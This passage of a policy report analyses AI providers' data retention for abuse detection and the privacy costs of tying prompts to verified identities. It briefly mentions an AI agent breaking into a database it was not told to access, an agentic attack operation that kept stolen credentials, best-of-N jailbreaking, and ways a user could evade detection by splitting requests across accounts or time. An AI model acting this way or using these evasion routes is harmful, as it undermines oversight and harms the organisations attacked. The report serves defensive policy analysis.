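To catch abuse that unfolds over several requests, a provider has to keep some information about the earlier ones, but it doesn't need their full text or the customer's legal name. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed in the summer of 2026 about how much they had to keep. Both now let some organizations store the text themselves, but little has changed for people with personal subscriptions.

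### Names, links and text

People who argue about whether a provider should "log" its customers may mean identifying each customer, linking a customer's requests to one another, or keeping what the customer wrote. A provider can do any of these without the others.

| What the provider keeps | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A verified name, with no record of requests | Find the customer if a victim or the police bring evidence | Notice a pattern of misuse itself |
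| A tally of blocked requests for each account, with no name or text | Notice an account that keeps testing the safeguards | Check whether the blocks were mistakes |
| Prompts and answers with no account label | Study new kinds of misuse and improve its classifiers | Tell whether one person sent two of the prompts |
| Text linked to an account under an invented name | Reconstruct a series of requests and suspend the account | Recognize the same person behind a new account |

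Checking a passport supplies only the name, which Anthropic didn't need in order to trace the distillation campaigns.

### Why one request may not be enough

Suppose a newspaper runs a treasure hunt, and a provider promises that its model won't solve the whole hunt for anyone. The solution requires a Latin translation, the time of a low tide and the former name of a street. If 1% of the provider's 10 million customers ask each kind of question in a given month, blocking Latin translations would turn away 100,000 people that month, nearly all of whom have never heard of the treasure.

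If the questions are unrelated, only one customer in a million (1% × 1% × 1%) would ask all three by chance, which is 10 people. If another 100 customers are hunting for the treasure, an account that has asked all three is ten times as likely to belong to a hunter as to anyone else.

The provider can find these accounts without keeping the text of their questions. It needs only three ticks beside each account, which it can erase after a month. But it has to know in advance which questions matter. If it learns of a fourth clue later, it can search past requests for that clue only if it kept their text. A hunter could also ask each question from a different account, and the provider would then have to link the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card, to see that one person had asked them all. Or the hunter could wait 31 days between questions, so that no two appear in the same 30-day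 record.

How much data a provider must keep to detect abuse varies from case to case. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this attack as a reason for keeping text, but a count of blocked requests might be enough to detect a clumsy attempt.

Other patterns depend more on what the requests say. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50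 organizations, in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A provider would probably struggle to recognize that operation from tallies alone.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts to its Fable and Mythos models, and their answers, for at least 30 days. It calls these models "Covered Models", meaning models that create elevated risk if someone misuses them. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both. Organizations with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn retention on to use the Covered Models, even through another company's cloud.

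By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and the access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

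Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, refused to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept its private questions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes objections from larger companies. A company that adds a supplier that stores sensitive data has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Many companies must also restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and those restrictions would exclude Anthropic's reviewers.

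In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that its business might suffer if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. It still considered retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19 and said it would continue to offer ZDR for its most capable models. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal interpreted this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. News that Anthropic would soften its rule leaked the day after OpenAI's preview, and on September 1 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that eight members of a financial-sector security group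 had spent months on it. Work on EFS therefore probably began before OpenAI's preview, although competition may have affected the timing.

### Leaving the text with the customer

PSP and EFS are similar from the customer's side. Suppose the bank with the file-analysis program uses either one and chooses to store the text itself.

1. The program sends a prompt. The provider's ordinary safeguards check it, and the model answers.
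2. The prompt and answer go into storage that the bank controls. The provider doesn't keep its own copy.
3. Automated software reads a series of the bank's stored requests together and looks for signs of misuse.
4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it sends an alert.
5. The bank's security staff look up the stored conversations and work out what happened.

Under the June rule, by contrast, the provider or its cloud partner stores the text, and Anthropic's reviewers can investigate it.

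| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic, or inside Amazon's or Google's cloud for customers of Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses that option |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic by default for data it stores; eligible customers can use their own | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer, if it chooses that option |
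| What automated review reads | Retained prompts and answers, analyzed together | Related prompts and answers | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
| What reaches the provider's staff | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | The alert's category and severity, without the text | No text, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer, although OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | The customer |

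OpenAI may use the category and severity to decide whether to restrict an account, even though its staff can't read the conversation. If the bank thinks the decision is wrong, it can appeal by showing OpenAI the relevant text. After a false alarm, the bank may therefore have to choose between revealing confidential text and accepting the restriction, so its privacy depends partly on how often the software is mistaken.

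EFS sends the alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, to the customer. It contains no prompts or responses, and the bank can feed it into the system its staff already use to track security incidents. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement what it learns when the software raises an alert. Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the checks and the data never leaves its environment.

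Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS. If a company chose only to hold its own keys, Anthropic would still store the text. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and for moving the data.

In August, before EFS was public, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. EFS has since moved Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position. Gogia also points out that ZDR moves the work of investigating to the customer. A large bank has staff for this, but Ana Ruiz's laboratory probably doesn't.

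Leaving the investigation to the customer works best when the customer is honest. The bank wants to know if an employee is misusing the model, a thief has its credentials, or an AI agent has broken into a database nobody told it to access. A company set up to resell access or copy the model would be investigating itself, though OpenAI can still act on its signal.

It is also unclear how well either scheme can detect coordination between customers. Alibaba's campaign used thousands of accounts, and Anthropic could compare them because it had their requests. If customers keep their text in separate storage under separate keys, the software needs a way to compare that text without collecting it in one place. Anthropic writes that EFS allows monitoring "across time and accounts", but its announcement doesn't explain how this would work for accounts belonging to different customers.

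Providers can reduce this risk by offering the schemes only to organizations they have vetted. Identity proofing then partly replaces retained text, because a provider that knows a customer well has less need to read the customer's text. Anthropic already makes a similar trade-off while it introduces EFS, letting eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal applications, subject to its real-time safeguards.

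### What is available, and to whom

EFS entered public beta on November 24, 2026, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). It works on Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, and support for Microsoft Foundry is due soon. Organizations have to apply, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the form doesn't guarantee access.

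OpenAI promised to begin introducing PSP in September and to publish a technical white paper. By November 6, its guide to data controls listed PSP as an option for ZDR customers with their own storage, and cited an appendix to the white paper.

The same guide allows OpenAI to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers if it tells them in writing. Under one alternative, Private Retention, OpenAI keeps their text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes the text from human review unless the law requires otherwise. The guide doesn't identify who holds the encryption keys. Under another, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that text where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

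OpenAI can keep some data even under ordinary ZDR. To avoid repeating work, it may store an encrypted, processed form of a prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that runs the model. It also scans images and keeps for manual review any that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report such material. Several API features, including stored files and batches of requests, aren't eligible for ZDR.

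Neither scheme covers consumers. OpenAI's ZDR controls don't apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for its Free, Pro and Max users because the company already kept their conversations, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that retention will continue for non-enterprise subscribers who use Mythos-class models. An independent security researcher who passes Anthropic's ID check and uses Mythos on a Pro plan therefore gives the company a verified name, a linked history and the full text of each request, while a bank that uses EFS can withhold the text.

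The bank's employees don't necessarily gain privacy either, because their employer now stores their prompts and its security team receives the alerts about them.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Keeping more data doesn't solve the problem of rare events. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 100 belong to abusers. Its detector catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest accounts. It would produce:

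- 90% × 100 = 90 correct flags
- 0.1% × 9,999,900 = about 10,000 false flags

Fewer than one flagged account in a hundred belongs to an abuser. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would shut out about 111 honest customers for each abuser. If it spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, the work would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year for one full-time employee. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 110,000 honest accounts.

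Linking requests by account can reduce the number of honest accounts a provider wrongly acts against, even if it keeps only a tally of flags for each account and no text. Suppose each account sends 1,000 requests a month, and a classifier that judges each request separately wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. An honest account would collect one false flag a month on average, and about 63% of honest accounts would collect at least one. If the provider acts only on accounts with eight or more flags, about 100 of the 10 million honest accounts would reach that number by chance.

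That calculation assumes the classifier's errors are random. But a computer security teacher may trigger the same false flag in every lesson and reach eight flags within a week, while a careful abuser stays at three. To tell them apart, someone has to read the requests or ask the customer about them.

Reading them doesn't require everyone's text to stay on the provider's servers. With the first detector, the provider would need to examine about 10,000 accounts, or 0.1% of the total. But it can't know which accounts those will be until the pattern appears, and by then it may need their earlier messages. This is the best argument for keeping all the text for a short time, but it doesn't show that the provider itself must keep it.

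Under EFS, an organization receives only the alerts about its own accounts. A bank that receives three alerts can ask the analysts involved and may resolve them in an afternoon. Individual subscribers have no security department to do this, so the provider has to investigate, rely on automated decisions, or accept more misuse.

### What the bank can't check

A customer that stores its own text still has to trust the software that reads it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't see it. Neither company makes the second promise, because its software has to decrypt the text to look for patterns. When the schemes were new, neither company had published an independent audit or precise criteria for what counts as a cyberattack.

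According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?*, when a customer holds the key, its cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with that key. The bank could notice if something decrypted its records at an unexpected time, but the log wouldn't show what the software did with the text afterwards.

Hardware could provide stronger evidence. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator can't look into. The processor computes a hash of the program's code and signs a report that contains it, a procedure called remote attestation. Sun and Guzzo (2026), in *Private AI*, present this combination as a way to protect prompts from an AI service's employees and infrastructure suppliers. The bank might use it as follows:

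1. An auditor inspects the monitoring software, confirms that it sends out only an alert's category and severity, and publishes the hash of the approved code.
2. When the software starts, the processor signs a report with the hash of the code it has loaded.
3. The bank's key service checks the signature and compares the two hashes. It releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The software reads the text inside the isolated area and sends out the alert.

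The bank would then have good evidence that the approved, unaltered program had received its key. It would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the auditor, and the hash wouldn't show whether the program's criteria for suspicious behavior were reasonable. Attesting the monitoring software also gives no assurance about the servers that run the model, which have to process the prompt to answer it and would need their own protection.

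Neither OpenAI's preview of PSP nor Anthropic's announcement of EFS mentions attestation, though OpenAI is at least exploring it. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such technology can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because any change to the code changes its hash. If the provider rewrites its software in response to a new kind of attack, the bank must either approve the new version before the software can read anything, or let the provider change the program without asking.

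## What are the privacy costs of tying requests to a named person?

An identity record holds a name, date of birth, document number and photograph, all of which a hotel may also have on file. A prompt history can be far more intimate, but a reader who doesn't know who wrote it can do little with it. Anyone who obtains both and can match them learns what a particular person was worried about, and when.

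### What a name adds to a prompt history

Osei, the payroll clerk, uses a system at work that logs every record he opens. His employer already knew his name and gave him the tasks, so the log mainly shows that he did his job. At home he pays for a chatbot. In one month he asks it about a lump in the neck, whether he can claim unpaid overtime, and how to tell his parents that he has left their religion. He hasn't raised any of this with his insurer, his manager or his parents, and each of them might treat him differently after reading his questions. They might also draw the wrong conclusion, since he may have asked about the lump for his brother.

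Osei would have less privacy if he asked at work. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* explains that employers manage their staff's chatbot accounts and can sometimes read the chats. But he can keep private questions out of a work account and would naturally ask them from his personal one.

A prompt history can reveal who wrote it even without an identity record. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly from searches for local landscapers and for people with her surname. The reporters had to identify people one at a time, but a thief with a table linking verified names to accounts could identify every user at once.

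Verification also makes it harder for people to separate themselves from their past requests. If a provider allows each person only one verified account, nobody can leave an old history behind by opening a new one.

Chats tend to reveal more than searches do. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, said that a chat includes the background a user provides and the exchange that follows, so a reader has little need to guess what the user intended (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*).

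### Court orders for millions of chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, and later sought ChatGPT users' conversations as evidence. On May 13, 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data", as OpenAI (2025) recounted in its objection. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days.

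OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists those affected by the court's preservation order: people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). The court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI had never stored ZDR requests, so it had none to preserve. Individuals were therefore more exposed than large organizations.

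The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended OpenAI's duty to keep saving new chats as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep saving output for accounts associated with dozens of web domains that the publishers named. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist in a store that only a small legal and security team at OpenAI can open.

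The publishers also wanted to read the chats. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and then asked the court for 120 million. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed, and that the publishers accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision on January 5, 2026.

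OpenAI (2025) had argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats. Stein accepted that chats containing no copied articles could still matter, because they might support OpenAI's fair use defense. On privacy, he relied on the smaller sample, the removal of personal details, and a protective order that limits how the parties can use the material. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose calls were secretly recorded, because the users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily.

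In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million anonymous chats (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*). Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations in its own copyright case.

None of these orders required users' verified names. The 20 million chats date from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so they predate OpenAI's ID check. The direct harm came from retention and would have been much the same if every user had been pseudonymous. But the court allowed disclosure partly because names would be removed from the sample, and the AOL case suggests that removing names may give users little protection. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*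 thought OpenAI might have avoided the dispute by collecting less data and keeping it for less time.

### Police requests

Police can ask an AI company for a known person's chats or for the identity of whoever wrote a particular chat. Investigators made the second kind of request in the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data. An undercover agent was talking to the administrator of several child-abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. In one prompt, the administrator asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek, according to heise online's *Precedent*. Investigators used the warrant to request the user's other conversations from OpenAI, along with the names, addresses and payment data on the account.

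OpenAI sent a spreadsheet whose contents are not public. Red Hot Cyber reported that investigators identified the suspect from details he had shared himself, so the spreadsheet may not have been decisive.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considered this warrant properly narrow because it described one prompt and two long, distinctive answers that almost certainly belonged to a single user. The worry is a "reverse prompt warrant", Pfefferkorn's term for a warrant for information on everyone who had typed a particular question. Police have sent Google similar warrants for search terms. If a state with a strict abortion law obtained one for questions about abortion pills, a service that didn't verify its users might return email addresses, some of them disposable, while one that had checked everyone's ID could return legal names.

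There are some legal barriers to police obtaining users' data. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe what the police are looking for, and EFF, a digital rights group, argues that bulk orders often fail this test. Stanford CIS (2026) argues that the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when companies may disclose customers' messages, covers AI companies and protects both prompts and answers as "contents". OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US police any content, and asks that requests "unambiguously identify" the account. It notifies the user first unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency.

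A user's identity record has weaker protection than their prompts. OpenAI will disclose a name, an email address and payment information in response to a subpoena, which usually doesn't require police to show a judge probable cause. Police ask for these details more often than they ask for conversations.

| Government requests received | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
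|---|---|---|---|
| Account details such as name and email | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| Prompts and answers | 75 | 146 | 2 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 | 0 |

The figures come from reports by OpenAI and Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. They exclude US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's total rose about two and a half times in six months, but the company has over a billion weekly users, so 146 requests for content is roughly one for every seven million users. These figures don't show mass disclosure to police, though it remains a risk.

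Most chats that reach court come from the user's own devices. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Washington Post review that found 12 court cases citing chatbot logs over two years. An ID check at OpenAI would have made no difference in at least two of them. In one, a Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars let police search his phone, where they found he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. In the other, a tire salesman in a dispute with his former employer had asked whether Yahoo could recover a deleted email.

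Identifying a user can also protect someone else. In May 2026, OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida user who had been describing plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. Police found that he had also been sending her anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

### Chats with a model as legal advice

People often ask a model about legal trouble before they ask a lawyer, and US courts disagree about whether the opposing side in a case may read those conversations. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, used Claude to work out possible defenses after he learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges.

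In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's exchanges with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it. Rakoff also found that the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect prompts and answers, train on them, and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. The separate protection for work that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation didn't apply either, he ruled, because Heppner had acted on his own.

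In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI materials of a plaintiff who had no lawyer. It reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an adversary (Perkins Coie, *Heppner and Gilbarco*). The law firm Mintz counts *Morgan v. V2X* as another protective ruling. A Texas court later found that privilege covered a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute (Gil, 2026, *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*). *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) calls Rakoff's ruling flawed and warns that it threatens the help people can get from AI with legal problems.

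Rakoff's ruling is relevant because he treated the provider's right to keep and share data as a reason to deny confidentiality. Identity verification played no part in the case, since the prosecutors already had Heppner's name and his papers. Someone whose provider stored nothing might have a stronger claim to confidentiality on that point, but would still face the objection that Claude isn't a lawyer.

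### Stolen ID images

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a company it used for customer support. Discord identified about 70,000 users whose government ID photos may have been exposed, while the hackers claimed to have more than two million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord had an incentive to report a low number, and the hackers a high one. The hackers also took names, usernames and email addresses, which could help someone connect a person's face and legal name with years of posts under a nickname.

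The support company had the photos because it used them to review appeals from users who disputed a decision about their age. Appealing a mistake with a passport therefore put users at more risk than accepting it.

The February 2026 reports about Persona, the company that OpenAI and Anthropic have used to check IDs, were about exposed code. Three security researchers found files that let anyone reconstruct the readable source code of a Persona web interface. Some of the news coverage did not distinguish what the files contained from what the researchers inferred from them.

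| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anyone could read 2,456 files of Persona's interface code | Shown; Persona confirmed the exposure |
| The software can compare faces with watchlists and look for politically exposed persons, such as senior officials | Shown in the code, which doesn't establish how often customers use these checks |
| Persona's software queries an OpenAI watchlist database | Alleged, on the basis of a web address containing "openai-watchlistdb" |
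| Persona runs a version of its service for US federal agencies | Alleged; Persona denies working with any federal agency |
| The exposure revealed customers' IDs or faces | Not shown; Persona says no personal data was exposed |

The Rage, which reported the findings, wrote that the address "appears to" query such a database and that part of the system "appears designed" for federal agencies. Gioino (2026) reported that the files were on a US government-authorized server. Persona said that it shut down the site, which it described as non-production, within an hour of learning of the report (*Post-incident review*, Harris, 2026). It later told Malwarebytes that no customer uses all 269 checks in the code (*Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*, 2026).

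One of the researchers, vmfunc (2026), published an email exchange with Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, and marked which of Song's statements outsiders could verify. Song wrote that the government site was still in development and that Persona was going through FedRAMP, the US process for approving cloud services for federal use. That would explain the site's name even if no agency was a customer.

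The episode shows that the same software can do much more than compare a face with a passport, and a customer who submits a selfie can't see which checks it will go through. It gives no evidence that a thief obtained anyone's passport from Persona. Keeping ID images at Persona and prompts at Anthropic limits what one break-in can reveal, because a thief would need to get into both companies, or find the record that links their data, to match a passport to a prompt.

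### When the company changes hands

Character.AI, which runs chatbots that act as companions and fictional characters, was once valued by investors at more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The assets it put up for sale included its users' conversations, and 42 state attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

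US bankruptcy law gives customers limited protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids transferring personal information, the company generally can't sell that information unless the court approves, after an independent ombudsman has had the chance to advise on the privacy risks. But many privacy policies allow a transfer in a merger or sale, so customers may have agreed to one without expecting it.

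The exception for minors is awkward for privacy advocates because Character.AI can apply it only if it knows which users are under 18. Better age checks would help it exclude minors' accounts more accurately but would also give it more sensitive data to sell. Linking adults' conversations to verified names would make those conversations more valuable to an unscrupulous buyer and more harmful if the buyer failed to keep them secure.

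OpenAI and Anthropic are not in such difficulty, and a sale of either company's records seems unlikely. But an intermediary that checks its own users' IDs may be a small startup like Ana Ruiz's website, and small startups often fail.

### Questions that people stop asking

Some people avoid asking a question if they think it may be linked to them. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney tested this in *Chilling Effects* (2016), using the June 2013 disclosures about US internet surveillance. He tracked monthly traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. His design, an interrupted time series, compares the level and trend of traffic before the disclosures with those afterwards.

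Traffic had been rising, but after the disclosures it fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on how Penney measured it, and then kept declining. Groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern. Fighting in Gaza had sent many readers to the article on Hamas in November 2012, which could have distorted the result, but the drop remained when Penney left that article out.

Penney had only totals, so he couldn't tell who had stopped reading or why. Public interest in terrorism may also have faded for other reasons. Wikipedia's readers feared a government, whereas an AI customer hands an ID to a company and may trust it more. But those readers didn't have to log in, let alone show a passport. The study is good evidence that surveillance can discourage lawful reading, but its percentages can't predict how an ID check would affect AI use.

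Evidence from AI users is more limited. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used chatbots based on language models. Some avoided tasks that required personal information, while others removed or falsified details in what they typed. Many kept using the chatbots anyway because they were useful, and some misunderstood what happened to their data. The interviews show that some people censor themselves with chatbots, but the sample is too small to show how often, and the study did not test an ID requirement.

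A provider running a randomized trial of ID checks to measure misuse could also test whether the checks discourage sensitive questions. It could compare the share of health, legal and political questions in the two groups, using automated counts that don't expose anyone's prompts. If people who passed the check asked a smaller share of these questions than similar people who were never asked for ID, that would be a harm that a count of lost customers would miss.

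### South Korea's real-name law

In July 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Online abuse had ruined people's lives in a series of cases, and the government wanted to reduce malicious comments and help victims find out who wrote them. Most people gave their name and resident registration number, a 13-digit national identifier. In 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 daily visitors.

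Users could still post under a nickname, but the website could identify them and had to keep their verification information while a post stayed up and for six months afterwards.

The measured benefit of South Korea's real-name law was small. The Korea Communications Commission found that malicious comments made up 13.9% of posts in 2007 and that the share fell by only 0.9 percentage points the following year, a relative drop of about 6%. The law may not have caused even that drop, since there was no comparison with similar sites it didn't cover. The economist Daegon Cho, in *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (2011), found somewhat better results, with less abusive language and only a temporary fall in participation.

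In July 2011, hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, and stole the details of about 35 million users in a country of roughly 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. Korean websites had collected those numbers before South Korea's real-name law, so the law didn't create the whole danger, but it gave large sites a legal reason to keep collecting identity data when they should have been collecting less. Unlike a leaked password, a registration number was almost impossible to change at the time.

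The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law on August 23, 2012. It accepted the law's aim but found that the law restricted free expression and people's control over their personal information without a clear public benefit. The number of illegal posts had not fallen meaningfully, and users had moved to foreign websites that the law didn't effectively reach. The court also noted the risk of leaks and the difficulty the law caused people without a registration number. The authorities had less intrusive options, such as tracing an IP address after a complaint, removing the post and making its author pay damages.

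Unlike the Korean websites, an AI provider can refuse a dangerous request before anyone is harmed. It may also need to verify only a small share of its customers. The Korean law applied to everyone who wanted to comment on a large site, and nearly all of them had done nothing wrong. It exposed most of the population to the risk of a data breach, and the resulting change amounted to less than one comment in a hundred.

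### Which laws bind a private provider

The Korean court was judging a law. When a provider decides for itself to ask for ID, constitutional protections often don't apply.

**Data protection.** The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies, including foreign ones that offer services to people in the EU. Its data minimization rule requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. A provider that only wants to keep banned users out would have to explain why it also needs a nationality or home address. Because the GDPR recognizes fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, the provider could still have good grounds for checking identity, but it would have to justify each item it collects.

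The GDPR has stricter rules for face checks. A face template that software uses to identify someone uniquely is biometric data, and processing it is forbidden unless an exception applies. An ordinary photograph isn't necessarily biometric data. The obvious exception is explicit consent, which a person must give freely. If Osei can't use the service without a selfie, his consent may not count, so a careful provider would offer another way to prove who he is. The GDPR gives the same protection to data about health, religion and political opinions, all of which turn up in prompts.

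The GDPR may also have shaped the outcome in the Times case. The settlement that ended the preservation order let OpenAI stop holding European users' chats. The most likely reason is that holding them risked conflict with European law.

The United States has no general equivalent, though some states regulate biometrics. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of a person's face geometry, and lets people sue companies that don't.

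**Anonymous speech.** The First Amendment protects anonymity well against the government. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is closer to asking a model a question. The Court struck down a rule that held back foreign communist publications until the addressee returned a card asking for them. The justices thought people would be reluctant to put their names to such a request.

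Neither case would help a customer who objects to Anthropic's own ID check, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. The cases would matter if Congress required providers to identify everyone, but courts might still uphold a narrower rule. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, despite the burden on adults. A requirement limited to help with dangerous biology or hacking would probably be easier to defend than one that covered questions about religion.

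The right to speak anonymously still offers some protection after a private company has collected a name. When someone sues an anonymous critic and wants a website to identify the critic, many US courts first require notice to the critic and some evidence that the claim is sound. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before disclosing their data in civil cases where it legally can, which would give them a chance to object.

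### The reply that payment already identifies people

Providers' defenders can fairly say that most of this exposure already exists. A paying customer has usually given a name, an email address and a card number, the details police request most often. Investigators in the Sherlock Holmes case asked for names, addresses and payment data for an account that, as far as anyone knows, had never been through an ID check. For a customer who pays with a personal card, verification adds little to what a court could find out.

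An ID check gives the provider more new information about people who don't pay, or whose card belongs to an employer or a relative, than about customers who pay with their own card. It also creates a record of faces and passports that a thief could steal. A bank can replace a stolen card within days, but a face is permanent and a passport takes time and money to replace. For ordinary paying customers, the strongest objection to ID checks is therefore the risk of a breach rather than the loss of anonymity toward the provider.

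Providers also promise to restrict how they use ID data, and regulators can punish a company that breaks such a promise. These promises help protect users against careless staff and aggressive marketing. But they can't stop a valid court order, which can suddenly override a deletion policy, as happened in the Times case.

The most dependable safeguard is to delete ID images as soon as a check is complete and keep only the result. A provider that did this would have no passport images to lose in a breach, although it would still hold any name it recorded. If a customer disputed a refusal, the provider would have to ask for the document again. The 70,000 users in the Discord breach had sent their IDs for this kind of appeal, so the vendor's mistake was probably keeping the photos after the appeals were over.

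## What happens to research that depends on a pseudonym?

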